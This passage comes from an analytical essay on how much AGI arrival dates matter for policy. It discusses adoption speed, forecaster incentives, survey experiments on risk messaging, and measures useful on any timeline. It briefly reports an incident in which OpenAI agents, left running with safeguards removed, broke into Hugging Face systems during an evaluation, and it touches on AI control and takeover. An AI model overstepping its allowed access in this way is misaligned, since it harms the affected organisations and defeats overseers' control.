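| AI companies use it for their own research | Under a year | 2028 | 2038 |
| New medicines reach patients | 10 years | 2038 | 2048 |
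| Most employers reorganise around it | 25 years | 2053 | 2063 |

A law that takes seven years from the end of 2026 would apply from the end of 2033. That would be in time for the medicines and the employers under either forecast, so legislators could ignore the disagreement about dates in those cases. It would be in time for the cyberattacks and the research only if AGI arrived in 2038.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that cyberattackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against drastic rules in this area depends on defenders keeping up. They argue that restricting access to the leading models gains little time because rivals can match those models within months, and that governments should put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand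 harm and recover from it. They suggest using AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, paying experts who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological material more carefully.

However, building resilience also takes time. If dangerous hacking tools will be widely available in a year, a government with money to protect only some hospitals has to choose which come first. With ten years, it can replace the old systems everywhere.

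The theory is harder to apply to AI companies' use of their own models. According to the guide, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that an AI company can adopt its own models almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, doesn't protect against accidents inside AI companies.

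*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

### What 2026 did to the argument

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November and restated the position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects occur. They want much more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

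Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. Many sceptics stop there, but they go on to ask whether regulators could make the trials faster, perhaps by replacing some of the testing with computer simulation.

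They also give recursive self-improvement more attention than the 2025 essay did. The guide had said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. A footnote conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. They now plan to measure progress towards it regularly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

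If neither a breakthrough nor a disappointment counts against a theory, its supporters need to say what would. Narayanan and Kapoor did so in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk. They said their view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within ten years, companies develop and deploy "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Nothing that happened in 2026 meets that condition.

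Both groups also said in the joint statement that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks then in use, perhaps even the third version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on that version with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup.

Both groups also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, they were too cautious. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

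These results are strong evidence about capability but weak evidence about adoption, because a computer can check a proof and people can use it without running a clinical trial or retraining a workforce. The economic figures Kapoor and Narayanan discussed in May still fitted their expectations. US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

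In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to do the adapting. Strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as top humans at learning a new job, so it could do much of the adapting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a system would not be normal, but they argue that nobody can build one in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

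Their reason for setting dates aside therefore includes a forecast that strong AGI will not arrive within about ten years. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is some evidence against that forecast, and the rejected research papers are some evidence for it. Someone unsure which evidence to trust can still use the adoption argument for employment or medicine, but should not rely on it when deciding how to supervise an AI company's internal research.

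### Forecasts that serve the forecaster

The second objection is about motive. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that ordinary technology hype is about a product that soon succeeds or disappoints, whereas the "deep hype" around AGI promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check that promise now, so it can attract money and attention for many years.

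The theory depends on AGI seeming both near and distant. A near arrival gives investors a reason to hurry and governments a reason to stay out of the way, but because the date is also uncertain and perhaps decades off, nobody can hold AGI's promoters to account when a year passes without it. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that changes in the dates companies predict often reflect their funding and competition. He notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 without an agreed definition of AGI, and that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it for their own purposes as $100 billion in profits.

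One of the paper's examples, a US Senate hearing on AI rules in May 2023, doesn't fit the common version of this complaint, in which companies tell investors AGI is near and tell regulators it is distant. At the hearing, Sam Altman warned about AGI's dangers, while Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, said AGI was not close. Belsunces Gonçalves reads such warnings as a way for executives to present themselves as responsible guardians and influence the rules. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Executives could predict early arrival to attract money, predict late arrival to avoid accountability, or warn of danger to gain influence, so almost anything they say would fit.

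His evidence is a selection of forecasts made by several people over fourteen years. The earliest is from 2011, when DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The latest is from June 2025, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI to begin around 2030. Differences between people's forecasts cannot show that any of them changed a date to suit a funding round. Legg's date is also only two years away, so his forecast is not an endlessly receding promise unless he postpones it.

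A small calculation shows how much to discount an interested forecast. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders really expect AGI within five years. They would say so publicly 90% of the time if they believed it, and 60% of the time if they didn't, because the forecast helps them raise money. Once they make the forecast, the chance that they believe it rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

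If the leaders had nothing to gain, and would make an insincere forecast only 10% of the time, the probability that they believe their forecast would rise to 90%. A financial interest therefore makes the statement much less informative, but does not make it evidence for the opposite view. The leaders could also be sincere and wrong.

Better evidence could separate sales talk from sincere forecasts that happen to help the company. Researchers could collect each executive's dated forecasts and check whether the predicted arrival moves earlier before funding rounds and later afterwards. They could also compare public statements with internal planning documents, which courts sometimes obtain in lawsuits. The one such comparison described earlier went against the sales-talk theory, because Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research sounded more modest than its private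 one.

Behaviour that costs a company money is also evidence of what it believes. A company that sincerely expects dangerous AI in a year should be willing to give up some revenue to prepare. Anthropic's six-week training delay is mild evidence of sincerity, though such a delay is easier for a company in the lead than for one that is behind.

The AI industry's forecasts could be too early on average even if everyone making them is sincere. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, and investors are more likely to fund founders who expect it soon. To measure this selection effect, researchers could ask job applicants for their forecasts before they join and compare those who take a job with those who don't. They could also score both groups' short-range predictions, since a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still have a good record.

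### Whether future dangers crowd out present ones

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Researchers had made a similar complaint in the same journal in 2016, warning that fears about AI's distant future could leave its current effects unstudied.

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) made a version of the argument after the autumn's warnings. They call the expectation that companies will soon build AGI "baseless", and say any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be minuscule. They think the race to build AGI is the greater danger. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the extra energy, while the world needs to cut emissions by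 18% before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe.

They also dispute that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face. They argue that the company trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. The models then completed their task in a way their designers had not intended, and OpenAI bears full responsibility.

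Their point about responsibility is sound but not very reassuring, because a model can do damage without human-like intentions, and other companies could make the same mistakes with stronger models. The argument about probability is weaker. Hattiangadi and colleagues list unknown obstacles that might prevent an intelligence explosion and conclude that the claim is highly uncertain. But uncertainty about whether something will happen is as much a reason to avoid a probability near zero as one near 100%. They also saw no evidence that AI could work out how to build AGI, but METR published its assessment of Anthropic the next day. That assessment is evidence about the process they dismissed, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

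People can make the climate argument without dismissing worries about AI takeover. If the race to build AGI burns too much fossil fuel, people who worry about the climate and people who worry about takeover both have a reason to slow it down.

Experiments can partly answer whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New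 York Times.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
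| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, while their concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce this fall. Its estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large fall unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read.

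This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories make readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, newspapers and foundations. A survey participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for everything else. To test the claim for institutions, researchers would need to track hearings, news coverage and grants over several years and see whether attention to present harms falls when attention to AGI rises.

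### How the public responds to a date

Many campaigners assume that people will demand action if they believe AGI is close. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested a version of this assumption by varying only the predicted date. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The survey took place in March 2024, and the texts named jobs from software engineer to nurse (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

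Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for limits on automation, a universal basic income or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading a forecast raised concern somewhat but did not change which policies people wanted.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. Participants who doubted the 2026 forecast turned out to be right. The difference between the forecasts' effects may be small, though, because one group can reach statistical significance while two miss it even when all three are much alike.

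The experiment had about 610 people in each group and would usually have detected a difference as small as a sixth of a standard deviation, so a large effect of the date is unlikely. But it concerned jobs, not takeover or extinction, and included no questions about rules for AI developers. Reading one text is also different from living through months of news like that of autumn 2026. The experiment did not test Brundage's claim that policymakers act only when a problem seems urgent, because the participants were members of the public.

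Which danger a campaign emphasises may matter more than when it says the danger will arrive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign about jobs and children may therefore win more supporters, but it could lead to a law about children's chatbots that does nothing about AI research. Anyone who wants rules for superintelligence would still have to explain why those rules are necessary.

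### Measures that are useful at any date

Several people have tried to reconcile the two sets of concerns. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive AI catastrophe from one that builds up from many smaller harms, which gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present damage. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible.

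The joint statement in Asterisk was signed by people who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming but support the same measures. Those measures would be useful for different reasons on different timelines.

| Measure | Use if AGI arrives soon | Use if it arrives late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety measures and their reasons for thinking a model is safe | Outsiders can challenge a weak safety case before the next model | Customers and regulators can compare products |
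| Independent auditors test models during and after training | They may find a dangerous ability before the company relies on the model | They learn which tests predict failures in ordinary use |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | Staff can reveal a secret intelligence explosion | Staff can reveal negligence |
| More technical expertise in government | Officials can understand a warning quickly | Officials can write better rules |
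| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | A misaligned AI has less power | An unreliable AI causes fewer accidents |
| Research on alignment, and on controls that work without it | Companies have more than one defence | Current models also misbehave |

The date still affects whether these measures are enough. *AI 2027* predicts that controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people, which would make these measures only a first step. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls can work without alignment, and that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic restrictions could do harm by worsening problems such as inequality.

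Some people who want drastic restrictions also complain about the attention given to dates. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US suggests that people keep discussing dates partly because it feels like a game with a right answer, but accepts that a careful estimate can be worth making to guide a person's own work and to persuade others.

The signatories' agreement on policy outlasted their agreement on a forecast. In November 2025 they all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project thought AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The measures in the table were still as useful after that change, but the signatories' agreement had not made them law. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research.
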